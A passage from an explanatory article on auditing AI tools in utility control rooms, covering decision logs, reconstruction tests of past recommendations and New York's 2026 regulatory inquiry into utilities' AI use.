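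Storage is not a serious obstacle. A tool that runs every five minutes makes about 105,000 runs a year. At 50 megabytes per run, a year's log would take up about five terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

The company can test the log by asking an engineer who wasn't on shift to reconstruct 20 past decisions chosen at random. The engineer should be able to rerun the tool, get the same recommendation, and explain what the operator did next. This exercise can reveal inputs missing from the log before a blackout occurs.

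Many utilities might fail such a test. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is one person's opinion, so the true share is unknown. The article also reports that companies' inability to audit AI output is holding back wider use.

### New York's inquiry

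Regulators in New York have begun to collect better information. On 17 September 2026, the state's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations by 16 November. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the utilities must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and state whether each system uses conventional machine learning or generative AI.

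New York's commission is examining how utilities use AI. Walton (2026) calls this an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, but so far it is an inquiry based on the utilities' own descriptions. The commission is concerned about invented answers, biased algorithms, wrong settings, cyberattacks and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions.

The inquiry's definition of AI covers any machine-based system whose predictions, recommendations or decisions influence real or virtual environments. A demand forecast clearly counts, although the European Commission's draft guidelines would not treat it as high-risk. Many conventional optimizers may count too. The inquiry could therefore give a much better picture of control-room tools than surveys that ask only whether a company uses AI. But much of the inventory will probably cover other work, since the known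 examples include predicting outages, analysing drone images and answering customers.

For each control-room tool, the commission could also ask how many known errors the utility has inserted in tests, how many its operators caught, and which version of the tool they were using, since a list of tools and policies won't show whether operators catch mistakes. It could then pick a past decision at random and ask the utility to reconstruct it from the log.
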